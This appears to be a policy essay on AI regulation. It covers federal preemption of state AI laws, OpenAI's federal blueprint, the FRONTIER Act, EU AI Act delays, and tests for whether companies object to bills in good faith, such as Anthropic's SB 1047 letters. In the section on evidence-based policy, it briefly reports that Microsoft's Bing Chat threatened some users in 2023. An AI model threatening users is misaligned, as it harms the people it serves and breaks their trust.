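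Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as did the Justice Department. The state rewrote the law before any court ruled, and in May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements." xAI's lawsuit belongs in the log as the company's own act. It shows that xAI objected to one state's law, but not what federal law the company would accept, and Musk had supported California's SB 1047.

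### The White House framework and Connecticut

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard." *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the plan as light-touch legislation that would override existing and future state AI laws. The plan would therefore set a low ceiling on AI regulation. As with the SECURE Data Act, a company that wanted one modest national law could support it, and so could a company that wanted almost no law.

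Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said that day that the framework "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence." He added that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge." The warning suggests CCIA would want even a federal law to impose few restrictions, though one line in a press statement is weak evidence.

CCIA also fought state bills that spring. It opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing on 4 March. After the bill passed, CCIA's state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, wrote to Governor Ned Lamont on 7 May to ask for a veto. He warned that the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment," but Lamont signed it.

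Opposing SB 5 doesn't show bad faith, since an association that sincerely wants Congress to act would oppose it too. But a veto in May would have left Connecticut with neither a state law nor a federal one, only a set of White House recommendations.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security + Technology, annotates the plan provision by provision. Under the plan, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states try out rules and Congress then adopts the ones that have caught on. OpenAI names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also covers frontier developers, as the foundation.

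At a minimum, companies would have to test their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year and report critical safety incidents. They would also have to secure unreleased models against theft and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI writes that "with this comprehensive federal framework in place," Congress should preempt state laws that address the same frontier safety risks. States could still legislate on other subjects, such as protecting young people.

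OpenAI is asking for federal rules that states could not exceed. The plan commits the company to much more than a speech would, because a legislator can copy the list into a bill and ask OpenAI to support it. The plan also puts the federal rules before preemption, which the moratorium did not.

Khan worries that Congress could reverse that order by accident. Congress can preempt state laws with one clause, but the federal rules depend on test methods, definitions and qualified auditors that don't exist yet. If Congress preempted first, SB 53 would stop applying before anything could replace it. OpenAI's wording guards against this only if "in place" means the federal system is operating, not just enacted.

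The blueprint's testing requirement is also weaker than it first looks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before release. But it could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. A government can refuse a license, so on this point OpenAI asked for less in 2026 than in 2023. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic published a rival framework that would let the government block or reverse releases that fail its tests.

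CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed and that the ones that passed mostly mirrored what companies already did. A national version of the three state laws OpenAI endorsed would therefore require little new from a large developer, and preemption would stop states from requiring more. OpenAI had also urged California's governor not to add state requirements while SB 53 was pending, so its later praise resembles employers' acceptance of Social Security after Congress had passed it. It counts in OpenAI's favor that it chose Illinois's requirement of independent audits for the whole country, since California and New York do not require them.

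### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Two days after OpenAI's blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Its three-year preemption would have covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

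Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new standards. It separately listed California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, as a law the draft would preempt. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself did not distinguish between the two groups, but the distinction matters. If Congress overrides a state law without putting a comparable rule in its place, preemption works as a moratorium on that subject.

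DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. Safety advocates thought it preempted too much. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, labor and civil society groups also opposed it. The draft offered three years without state laws on model development. An industry group could have opposed it because three years was too short and it wanted stronger preemption, or because it objected to the safety frameworks and did not want the federal rules.

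The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the part on frontier models and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that have revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those that have revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to hire a federally licensed private body to assess their safety measures continuously.

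The preemption clause became much narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. They could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. AB 2013 would probably survive, because training data is not one of the three areas. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing safety laws would survive.

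The July bill came close to what OpenAI had asked for in June:

| | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Laws on the same frontier safety risks | Developer duties in three areas |
| Annual independent audit | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Outside review of models | CAISI tests before release | Licensed private bodies assess the largest developers |
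| Government power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary can suspend it |

The biggest difference is in the last row. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and 90 days on a final one. The company could ask for a hearing and go to court. OpenAI could object to that power without contradicting its blueprint, but it could hardly object to the audits or the incident reports.

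On 28 July Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, with praise for the bill from nine organizations. The organizations included safety groups, think tanks and Fathom, which supports independent verifiers, but no AI company or industry association. As with the Senate committee's page on APRA, a company's absence doesn't show that it opposed the bill.

### The Senate talks

In September, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune were negotiating a separate bill. It would have given developers a duty of care, legally requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which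 relayed a Reuters report.

A bill with those terms would be a demanding test for companies that say they want uniformity, because it combines broad preemption with a federal power that neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's blueprint contains. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI developers commented privately on the unpublished draft. Like the early comments on the RAISE Act, these may be the best evidence of what each company wanted, but only the senators' staff and the companies could release them.

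Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote publicly on 9 September that several "serious" proposals were circulating and that Congress should act before it adjourned. He asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection." By Gold's account, he did not pick one of the bills. Still, OpenAI will have trouble opposing the next bill over its drafting after asking legislators not to wait for perfection.

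The talks stalled before the midterm elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Two weeks later Cruz said that he did not yet have bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). These disagreements among politicians could have stopped the bill even if no company had opposed it, so its delay is weak evidence about the companies.

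### The change to a floor

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced the ceiling with what she calls "floor preemption." The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

Someone would have to decide which laws are "more protective." A state law might require faster incident reports than the federal law but less thorough audits. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, the answer could depend on how much weight the judge gave each part. If it compared them provision by provision, a company would have to follow the state's deadline and the federal audit rules, which is close to the patchwork it wanted to avoid.

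In early December the revised text was still unpublished, and the United States had no federal law on frontier AI safety. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the July version pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one. The executive order and California's SB 53 remained in force, but Colorado had already replaced the AI Act that the Justice Department sued over.

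### How much does the patchwork cost?

CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law. Ben Winters and Ethan Weiland of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, used a Vanderbilt University database and found 1,065 bills, of which governors had signed 219 by August. Winters and Weiland, who criticize the patchwork argument, counted more enacted laws than the industry group did, probably because the two lists use different definitions of an AI bill.

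The totals matter less than what the laws require. Many AI bills set up a task force or provide funding. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) cites a narrower list of bills that apply only to the private sector and are not limited to one industry. In July 2025, the list had 56 bills, only six of which had passed.

That is a good reply to anyone who counts each of a thousand bills as a burden, but it is incomplete. A July list could not count SB 53 or the RAISE Act as enacted, because governors signed them later that year, and these are the laws that matter most to frontier developers. Winters and Weiland also point out that AI bills were only about 0.4 percent of all state bills, but that share is little guide to cost, because six laws could be very expensive if they conflicted.

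The relevant cost of a patchwork is the extra amount a company pays to obey several laws instead of one. Suppose one state's safety law costs a developer $10 million a year, and obeying three similar laws costs $12 million in total because the company can reuse most of the work, so the patchwork costs $2 million. A federal ceiling with the same rules as one state's would save that $2 million, while a moratorium would save all $12 million. Someone who quotes $12 million as the cost of the patchwork is including the $10 million the company would spend to obey a single law.

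CCIA's best-known estimate has this problem on a larger scale. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from businesses adopting AI faster. So the figure is mostly a forecast of economic growth, based on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. To use it as an argument for a ceiling, one would need to know how much of the faster adoption comes from uniform rules and how much from fewer rules, because strict federal rules might slow adoption too.

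### The best case for national rules

CSIS's comparison of state and international rules offers a better argument than the cost estimate. The state frontier bills share the same main duties for developers, who should assess and reduce severe risks and publish a document explaining how they do so, but the details differ. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53's deadline depends on how severe the incident is. The bills also differ in which companies they cover and how they define a catastrophe.

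A developer can usually satisfy all of these laws by following the strictest rule on each point, but it has to track every definition and send similar reports to several governments. A model sold nationwide may also end up following the strictest state's rules, which residents of other states had no vote on. People in states without a safety law, meanwhile, depend on what California and New York decide. A national law would fix both problems.

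OpenAI points out that the federal government also has classified intelligence and expertise on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons that states lack. Testers need these to judge whether a model could help someone build such a weapon. Khan agrees that these are real advantages, though agencies would first have to arrange clearances and ways to share the data.

These are strong reasons for Congress to pass a law but weaker reasons for a ceiling, because federal experts could test models while Illinois kept requiring audits. CSIS suggests that letting states experiment could even bring a federal law sooner, by showing Congress which rules work. The case for a ceiling depends on whether the burden of the extra state duties outweighs their benefits, which CCIA's bill count and budget forecast don't show.

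### Do companies resist the federal rules too?

The sharpest criticism is that the industry complains about the patchwork of state laws but won't make concessions to end it. *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference* argues that if differing state laws threatened American AI, companies would name the federal rules they could accept and trade them for preemption. Instead, the industry opened by asking for a ten-year ban on state AI laws and offered nothing in return. The paper argues that the industry behaved the same way in the fight over ADPPA.

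The essay also argues that state laws do not seem to be seriously harming the AI industry, since venture capital funding for American AI startups rose 85 percent in 2025 to $211 billion. This is its weakest argument, because investment might have grown even faster without those laws, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act only in the last two weeks of that year.

The essay concedes that companies in the industry differ, and OpenAI's later conduct shows why that matters. The essay treats the Colorado lawsuits as undecided, so it seems to predate the state's rewrite of its law in May and OpenAI's blueprint in June. In the blueprint, OpenAI named federal duties, including one stricter than California's, and asked for preemption in exchange, which is roughly what the essay said the industry had failed to do. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but it won't pass the same-content test until it supports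 a bill with those duties.

The criticism fits CCIA better. In its veto request, its cost estimate and its response to the White House framework, CCIA argues for fewer or lighter rules and never names a federal duty it would accept. It could answer the criticism by naming one.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while saying it would prefer a federal framework, and the federal framework it published in June would give the government more power than OpenAI's would. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to want preemption only to escape rules, though it could still oppose a particular federal bill. The entries for Google, Meta and Microsoft on each of these federal proposals still need to be filled in from the companies' own letters and statements, so an empty entry is not evidence that a company said nothing.

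The revised FRONTIER Act will make the companies' answers easier to compare. OpenAI asked for preemption, so it could oppose a floor without contradicting itself. But the July version combined preemption with audits and incident reports. If OpenAI rejects the floor, legislators can ask whether it would support the bill with the preemption clause restored.

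## Checking "it is too early"

A company can agree that a legislature is the right one to act but argue that it should wait. It may say that a law written now would rest on guesses about a fast-changing technology and that its mistakes would be hard to correct. This objection is harder to check than a call for Congress to act, because a company can repeat it every year without contradicting itself.

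### When waiting is worth it

Waiting has value when evidence is coming and the decision would be hard to reverse. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. If they expect the technology to improve quickly, they can be better off postponing a full commitment, even as AI becomes more attractive. A legislature is in a similar position if it has to define a "dangerous model" and expects the definition to be out of date within a year. But the paper warns that its result is not an argument for delay in general, because a company may learn more from using a technology than from waiting.

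Suppose a safety rule costs companies $10 million a year. There is an even chance that the risk is serious, in which case the rule prevents $30 million of harm a year. Otherwise it prevents none. In a year, everyone will know which is true. The average benefits over ten years, minus the costs, are:

| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way to repeal | 10 × (15 − 10) | $50 million |
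| Wait a year, then adopt only if the risk is serious | ½ × 9 × (30 − 10) | $90 million |
| Adopt now, repeal after a year if the risk is not serious | 5 + ½ × 9 × (30 − 10) | $95 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, adopt anyway | 9 × (15 − 10) | $45 million |
| Wait a year, adopt if the risk is serious, but prevent only half the harm | ½ × 9 × (15 − 10) | $22.5 million |

The company's argument is strongest against a permanent rule, which does much worse than waiting. A rule that legislators can repeal does slightly better than waiting, so a company that mainly fears locking in a mistake should be willing to discuss a law with an expiry date or a scheduled review. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a revisable rule of this kind, in which a regulator sets a limit on development and moves it later or sooner as evidence about safety comes in.

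### Why waiting can cost more

The last row of the table is a simple version of a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early on, a society could still control a new technology but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adapt to the technology in the meantime, and those who benefit from it resist later controls.

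Delay is most dangerous when harm spreads quickly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in such cases waiting for complete information can cost orders of magnitude more than acting early. Its example is an AI system connected to critical infrastructure, whose failure could spread to other systems. The argument is weaker for harms that grow slowly and can be repaired afterward by courts or agencies.

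The first half of Collingridge's dilemma is the company's own argument, so the dilemma doesn't settle the dispute in favor of early laws. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct, and to keep several technical options open so that society doesn't depend on any one.

Evidence may also not emerge on its own, because companies hold much of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. The paper proposes 15 goals for regulation that would help governments find and study AI risks, and argues that such rules should come first.

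A company that says there is too little evidence should therefore find it easier to support a duty to report incidents than a limit on what it can release. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that new rules should wait until we understand the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. The next year his firm lobbied for a veto of New York's RAISE Act, which included a reporting duty. The firm could reply that it objected to other parts of the bill, but then it should be able to name a reporting law it would support.

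### When no date would be late enough

In *Microcosmographia Academica* (1908), a satirical guide to university politics, the Cambridge classicist Francis Cornford describes the "Principle of Unripe Time," by which people should not do what they now think right "because the moment at which they think it right has not yet arrived." He adds that time is like the medlar, a fruit that tends to go rotten before it is ripe. He also describes a politician who believes that "something ought to be done, only not anything that anyone now desires," which is close to endorsing regulation while opposing each bill.

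Cornford thought such people were rarely dishonest and usually acted out of fear. A company's lawyers may sincerely fear every draft they read, but the effect on legislation is the same as if they were lying.

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) catalogs 12 arguments of this kind, which accept climate change but justify doing little about it. One is that other countries emit more, and another is that others will take advantage of whoever acts first. According to the paper, these arguments often set unrealistic conditions, so that someone else must always move first. Under a third argument, "policy perfectionism," policymakers must be so careful not to lose public support that ambitious policy never starts.

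The typology helps readers recognize an argument, but not judge the person who makes it. A trade union and an oil company can make the same point about lost jobs and want very different policies. Lamb and colleagues write that such arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. They drew up the first list from their own expertise and refined it using testimony and news articles, so it doesn't show how common each argument is or how often it succeeds. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because scientists had much firmer evidence on climate change in 2020 than anyone has on some of the risks that AI laws address.

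Casper and colleagues make a similar comparison with tobacco. They print three quotations calling for more evidence and ask readers to guess the source of each. The sources are a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, an opponent of climate action in 1990, and members of Congress writing about California's AI safety bill in 2024. The quotations are strikingly similar, but careful people with a good reason to wait would use much the same words.

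### The test

To check the objection that it is too early, an observer asks whether the company said what would make the time right, and whether it acted once that happened. A useful condition names an event that outsiders can verify and the company can't postpone, along with a rule the company would then accept. "When the science is clearer" names no such event and no rule, and the company can always say the science is still unclear. "Once the standards body publishes its testing standard, we will support mandatory tests" meets all three requirements if someone else controls the standard.

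Conditions can look specific and still be hard to check. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani and 16 co-authors, 2024) set out four milestones, the first being a taxonomy of AI risks. Casper and colleagues reply that nobody could say when the milestones had been met, and that a database of AI risks published earlier that year had arguably met the first one already. They add that five of the 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose, though it later added a general note that some authors had such ties.

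If a company gives no condition, the observer should note that in the log and ask for one in writing. Companies make many objections in a hurry, so a missing condition is not yet evidence of bad faith. The case for bad faith is stronger if the company declines to give a condition, or meets its own condition and then names another.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. He said it should be able to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards." A month later, Time magazine published documents on OpenAI's lobbying in Europe that it had obtained through freedom of information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the company had tried to weaken significant parts of the draft AI Act.

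The Act places strict duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on systems it classes as high-risk. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI told European officials: "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." GPT-3 was a language model that preceded ChatGPT. The company accepted that people could put it to high-risk uses, but did not want the law to class all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Google and Microsoft argued that the duties should fall mainly on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use.

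OpenAI asked officials to scrap an amendment that would have covered systems producing text or images that people could mistake for human work. It said the Act's labeling rules were enough. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions, and permission to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a lengthy assessment.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It set a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments, for "foundation models," which are powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. OpenAI told Time it had supported this separate category. An OpenAI spokesperson also said that policymakers had asked for the 2022 paper, that the draft had changed a lot since, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

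Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Time that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. A Commission source recalled that at a June 2022 meeting the company had worried about overregulation without saying what good regulation would look like.

The documents don't show that Altman misled the Senate. OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before he testified, and it was about GPT-3 and similar systems, not the most powerful models of 2023. A company could sincerely want licenses for the strongest models and lighter rules for older ones. The paper was also mostly about which systems the law should cover. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI also pushed to delay transparency requirements, but Perrigo mentions no such request in his account of the documents.

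OpenAI did poorly on the first part of the test in 2022. As Perrigo describes it, the paper named no capability or event that would have led the company to accept the high-risk label for a later model. OpenAI did better in 2023, when it supported a category with real duties, although they were much lighter than those of the category it had opposed. In the same month as his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon said the company had no plans to leave.

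Altman's request for licensing is more useful for judging what came later, because it committed OpenAI to the view that it was already time to regulate. The company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In March 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, and in May Altman told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down," according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint again called for mandatory duties, but it gave the government no power to block a release.

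Models became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, so OpenAI can't explain its smaller request by saying it was too early for licensing. It may have changed its mind about licensing, which is legitimate, but it should say why. The Senate draft of September 2026, which included a power to block unsafe models, came closest to Altman's original request, but OpenAI did not publicly back it.

### Delay after a law has passed

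Companies can also call an existing law "too early" by asking for a later start date. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were due to apply in stages, with many of the high-risk ones starting in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying that date to when technical standards and other support become available, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. Standards turn a general duty, such as managing risk, into steps a company can follow.

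The EU settled on fixed dates instead. Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit now begin on 2 December 2027, and duties for those built into products begin on 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to let companies see the standards and guidelines before the duties begin. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat it as a broad pause. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* noted that the same law bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

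The missing standards are a good reason for delay, because a company that must comply without them may spend heavily on the wrong system. Anyone can also check whether the standards have been published. For each company that asked for more time, an observer should record its reason and the date it wanted. If the standards appear in 2027 and a company that cited them asks for another postponement, it will need a new reason. The fixed dates also have an advantage over the Commission's proposal, because companies often help to write technical standards, and a start date that depends on the standards could reward them for working slowly.

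Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act in 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree in the regular 2025 session, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), and then moved the start to 30 June 2026. IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reported that this date was "a point of contention" among the companies the law covered.

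In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge in xAI's lawsuit blocked the state from enforcing the law. Four days later legislators introduced a replacement, which drew on the recommendations of a working group Polis had set up the previous fall, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. Polis signed it on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

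| | EU high-risk duties | Colorado AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | August 2026 | February 2026 |
| Later start | December 2027, or August 2028 in products | June 2026, then January 2027 |
| What happened to the duties | Mostly postponed | Several removed |

The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programs and assess their systems' impact. The replacement drops these duties and relies mainly on disclosure. According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), the old law will now never take effect. Cornford joked that people ask for a "Fair Trial" only for the system that already exists. Colorado's first AI law was never tried, so nobody learned what its impact assessments would have cost or whether they would have found any discrimination.

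Some companies that asked for more time may not have wanted to remove the duties. The old law may have been too broad, as Polis feared, and the replacement had support from both parties. But granting a delay also gives opponents time to reopen the whole law. Now that Colorado's companies have a version with lighter duties, a request to postpone it too would be much harder to defend.

### Waiting because of China

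Some companies and politicians argue that strict rules must wait because they would help China overtake the United States in AI. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice." He quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030," and Google's statement that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition."

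Abiri says the argument holds only if a faster country gains a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down substantially, and winning the race without safeguards makes the country safer. He doubts all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, so in his view any lead gained through deregulation would soon disappear. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty. Unregulated models could help criminals and hostile states with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whichever country built them.

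The argument for waiting is stronger than Abiri allows in at least one respect. If the country's lead is only a few months, a rule that delays each release by that long could erase it. Even a temporary lead may matter at a decisive time, such as when AI begins to help design weapons or better AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries who don't share American values.

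China has also adjusted its own rules, as Abiri acknowledges. Its July 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing before release. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. But the final rules still required security assessments and algorithm filings. A company that says America should not regulate until China does must explain why these requirements don't count as regulation.

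Talk of China is a poor guide to how a company will act on a bill, because companies that describe the same race can disagree about which laws it rules out. Anthropic also told the White House in 2025 that it supported strengthening American dominance, and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. Yet that year it lobbied against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, the Future of Life Institute reports, while Google, Meta and OpenAI supported federal preemption.

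An observer can ask a company how long a duty would delay its work, and what China would have to do before the company would accept that duty. Having to wait for a 90-day government test before releasing a model could clearly affect a race with China, but having to publish a safety plan the company has already written would hardly slow it down. If the company names no Chinese action that would be enough, waiting will not resolve its objection.

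Many AI bills, such as California's AB 1018, have little to do with the race. AB 1018 would require businesses and government agencies to tell people when an automated system helps decide whether they get a job, an apartment or a public benefit, and to let them appeal. Developers would have to test their systems for bias. In September 2025 the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, held it over to the next year, the third session in a row it had stalled. CalMatters (2025) reported that this gave her time to negotiate with the governor and more than 70 opponents.

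The objections in that report were about cost, jobs, patient care and the bill's effects outside California, and none was about China. Some were substantial. For example, the body that makes policy for the state's courts estimated the cost to the state at up to $300 million a year. TechNet, whose members include Apple, Google and OpenAI, said in video ads that the bill would stifle job growth.

In the weeks before the pause, legislators had exempted generative AI models and delayed the requirement for developer audits until 2030. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a sponsor of the bill, said she had never seen as many lobbyists try to kill an AI bill as in this one's final week. The lobbying doesn't show that every opponent acted in bad faith, since hospitals and courts use automated systems themselves and the amendments left their main costs in place. But an opponent whose only complaint was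 that audits would come too soon now had more than four years to prepare for them.

Legislators amended AB 1018 again on 28 August 2026, and it was awaiting a vote in the state Senate on 1 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026). They had more success that session with a narrower bill, SB 947, which would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that SB 947 had passed the legislature by mid-September. Companies that asked for more time on AB 1018 in 2025 have had a year to say which version they would accept.

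## Checking "the bill is badly drafted"

"The bill is badly drafted" is the easiest standard objection to check, because legislators can rewrite a clause within weeks and see how the company responds. California legislators did this in August 2024 with SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Several of the companies and politicians involved explained their positions in letters that are now public.

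### The amendment test

The amendment test asks whether a company's opposition ended or softened once legislators made the change it had asked for. It has four steps:

1. List every fault the company named, in its own words, with the change it requested.
2. Set aside the objections that no amendment could meet.
3. Compare the new text with each remaining request, and mark the fault as repaired, partly repaired or unrepaired.
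4. Find the company's next statement and note whether it dropped the objection, repeated it or raised a different one.

Legislators can fix a vague term, a low threshold or an excessive penalty by changing a few words, but no rewording of a state bill will satisfy a company that wants Congress to act instead or thinks all regulation is premature. Letters often mix these two kinds of objection. On 22 August 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Governor Gavin Newsom that it opposed SB 1047 "as drafted," though it said government had an "important and appropriate role" in regulating AI. The first reasons it gave were that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal efforts. New wording could not have fixed either problem, even though "as drafted" suggests a request for better drafting.

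A new objection in the fourth step may be made in good faith. Suppose a company asks for 15 days instead of three to report an incident, and gets them. It couldn't have objected earlier to a clause that legislators added in the same amendment. But if it now objects to a fine that was in the bill from the start, the observer should ask why it didn't mention the fine before.

### Anthropic's list

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early version would have required developers to set up safety programs before training a model, then assess its risks and undergo outside audits before releasing it. It would also have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee all this.

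On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) sent legislators a "support if amended" letter. The company agreed that developers should publish safety plans, be honest about them and have an incentive to make them work. But it objected that the state could seek large penalties from a company whose plan fell short of official standards, even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own plans and be liable if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe.

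The letter is unusually useful for the test because Anthropic committed itself in advance. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all its changes, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some. The table shows how its main requests fared:

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What legislators did in August |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, penalize only missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly agreed: they narrowed the state's powers, but the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm |
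| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly agreed: they abolished it but moved some of its powers to another agency |
| Let the quality of a safety plan affect liability for a catastrophe | Agreed |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Did not agree |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Did not agree |
| Drop identity checks on large buyers of computing power | Did not agree |

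On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic (2024) now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. It also thought companies like itself could manage the burden of complying.

Anthropic never wrote that it supported the bill, and it didn't ask Newsom to sign it. But its opposition softened after legislators met some of its requests, as one would expect if its objections were in good faith. This happened while the bill could still fail, when Anthropic could have kept objecting with few consequences. Anthropic evidently cared less about the three requests that legislators refused than about the first two, and an observer could not have learned this from the July letter alone.

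### OpenAI's letter and its former employees

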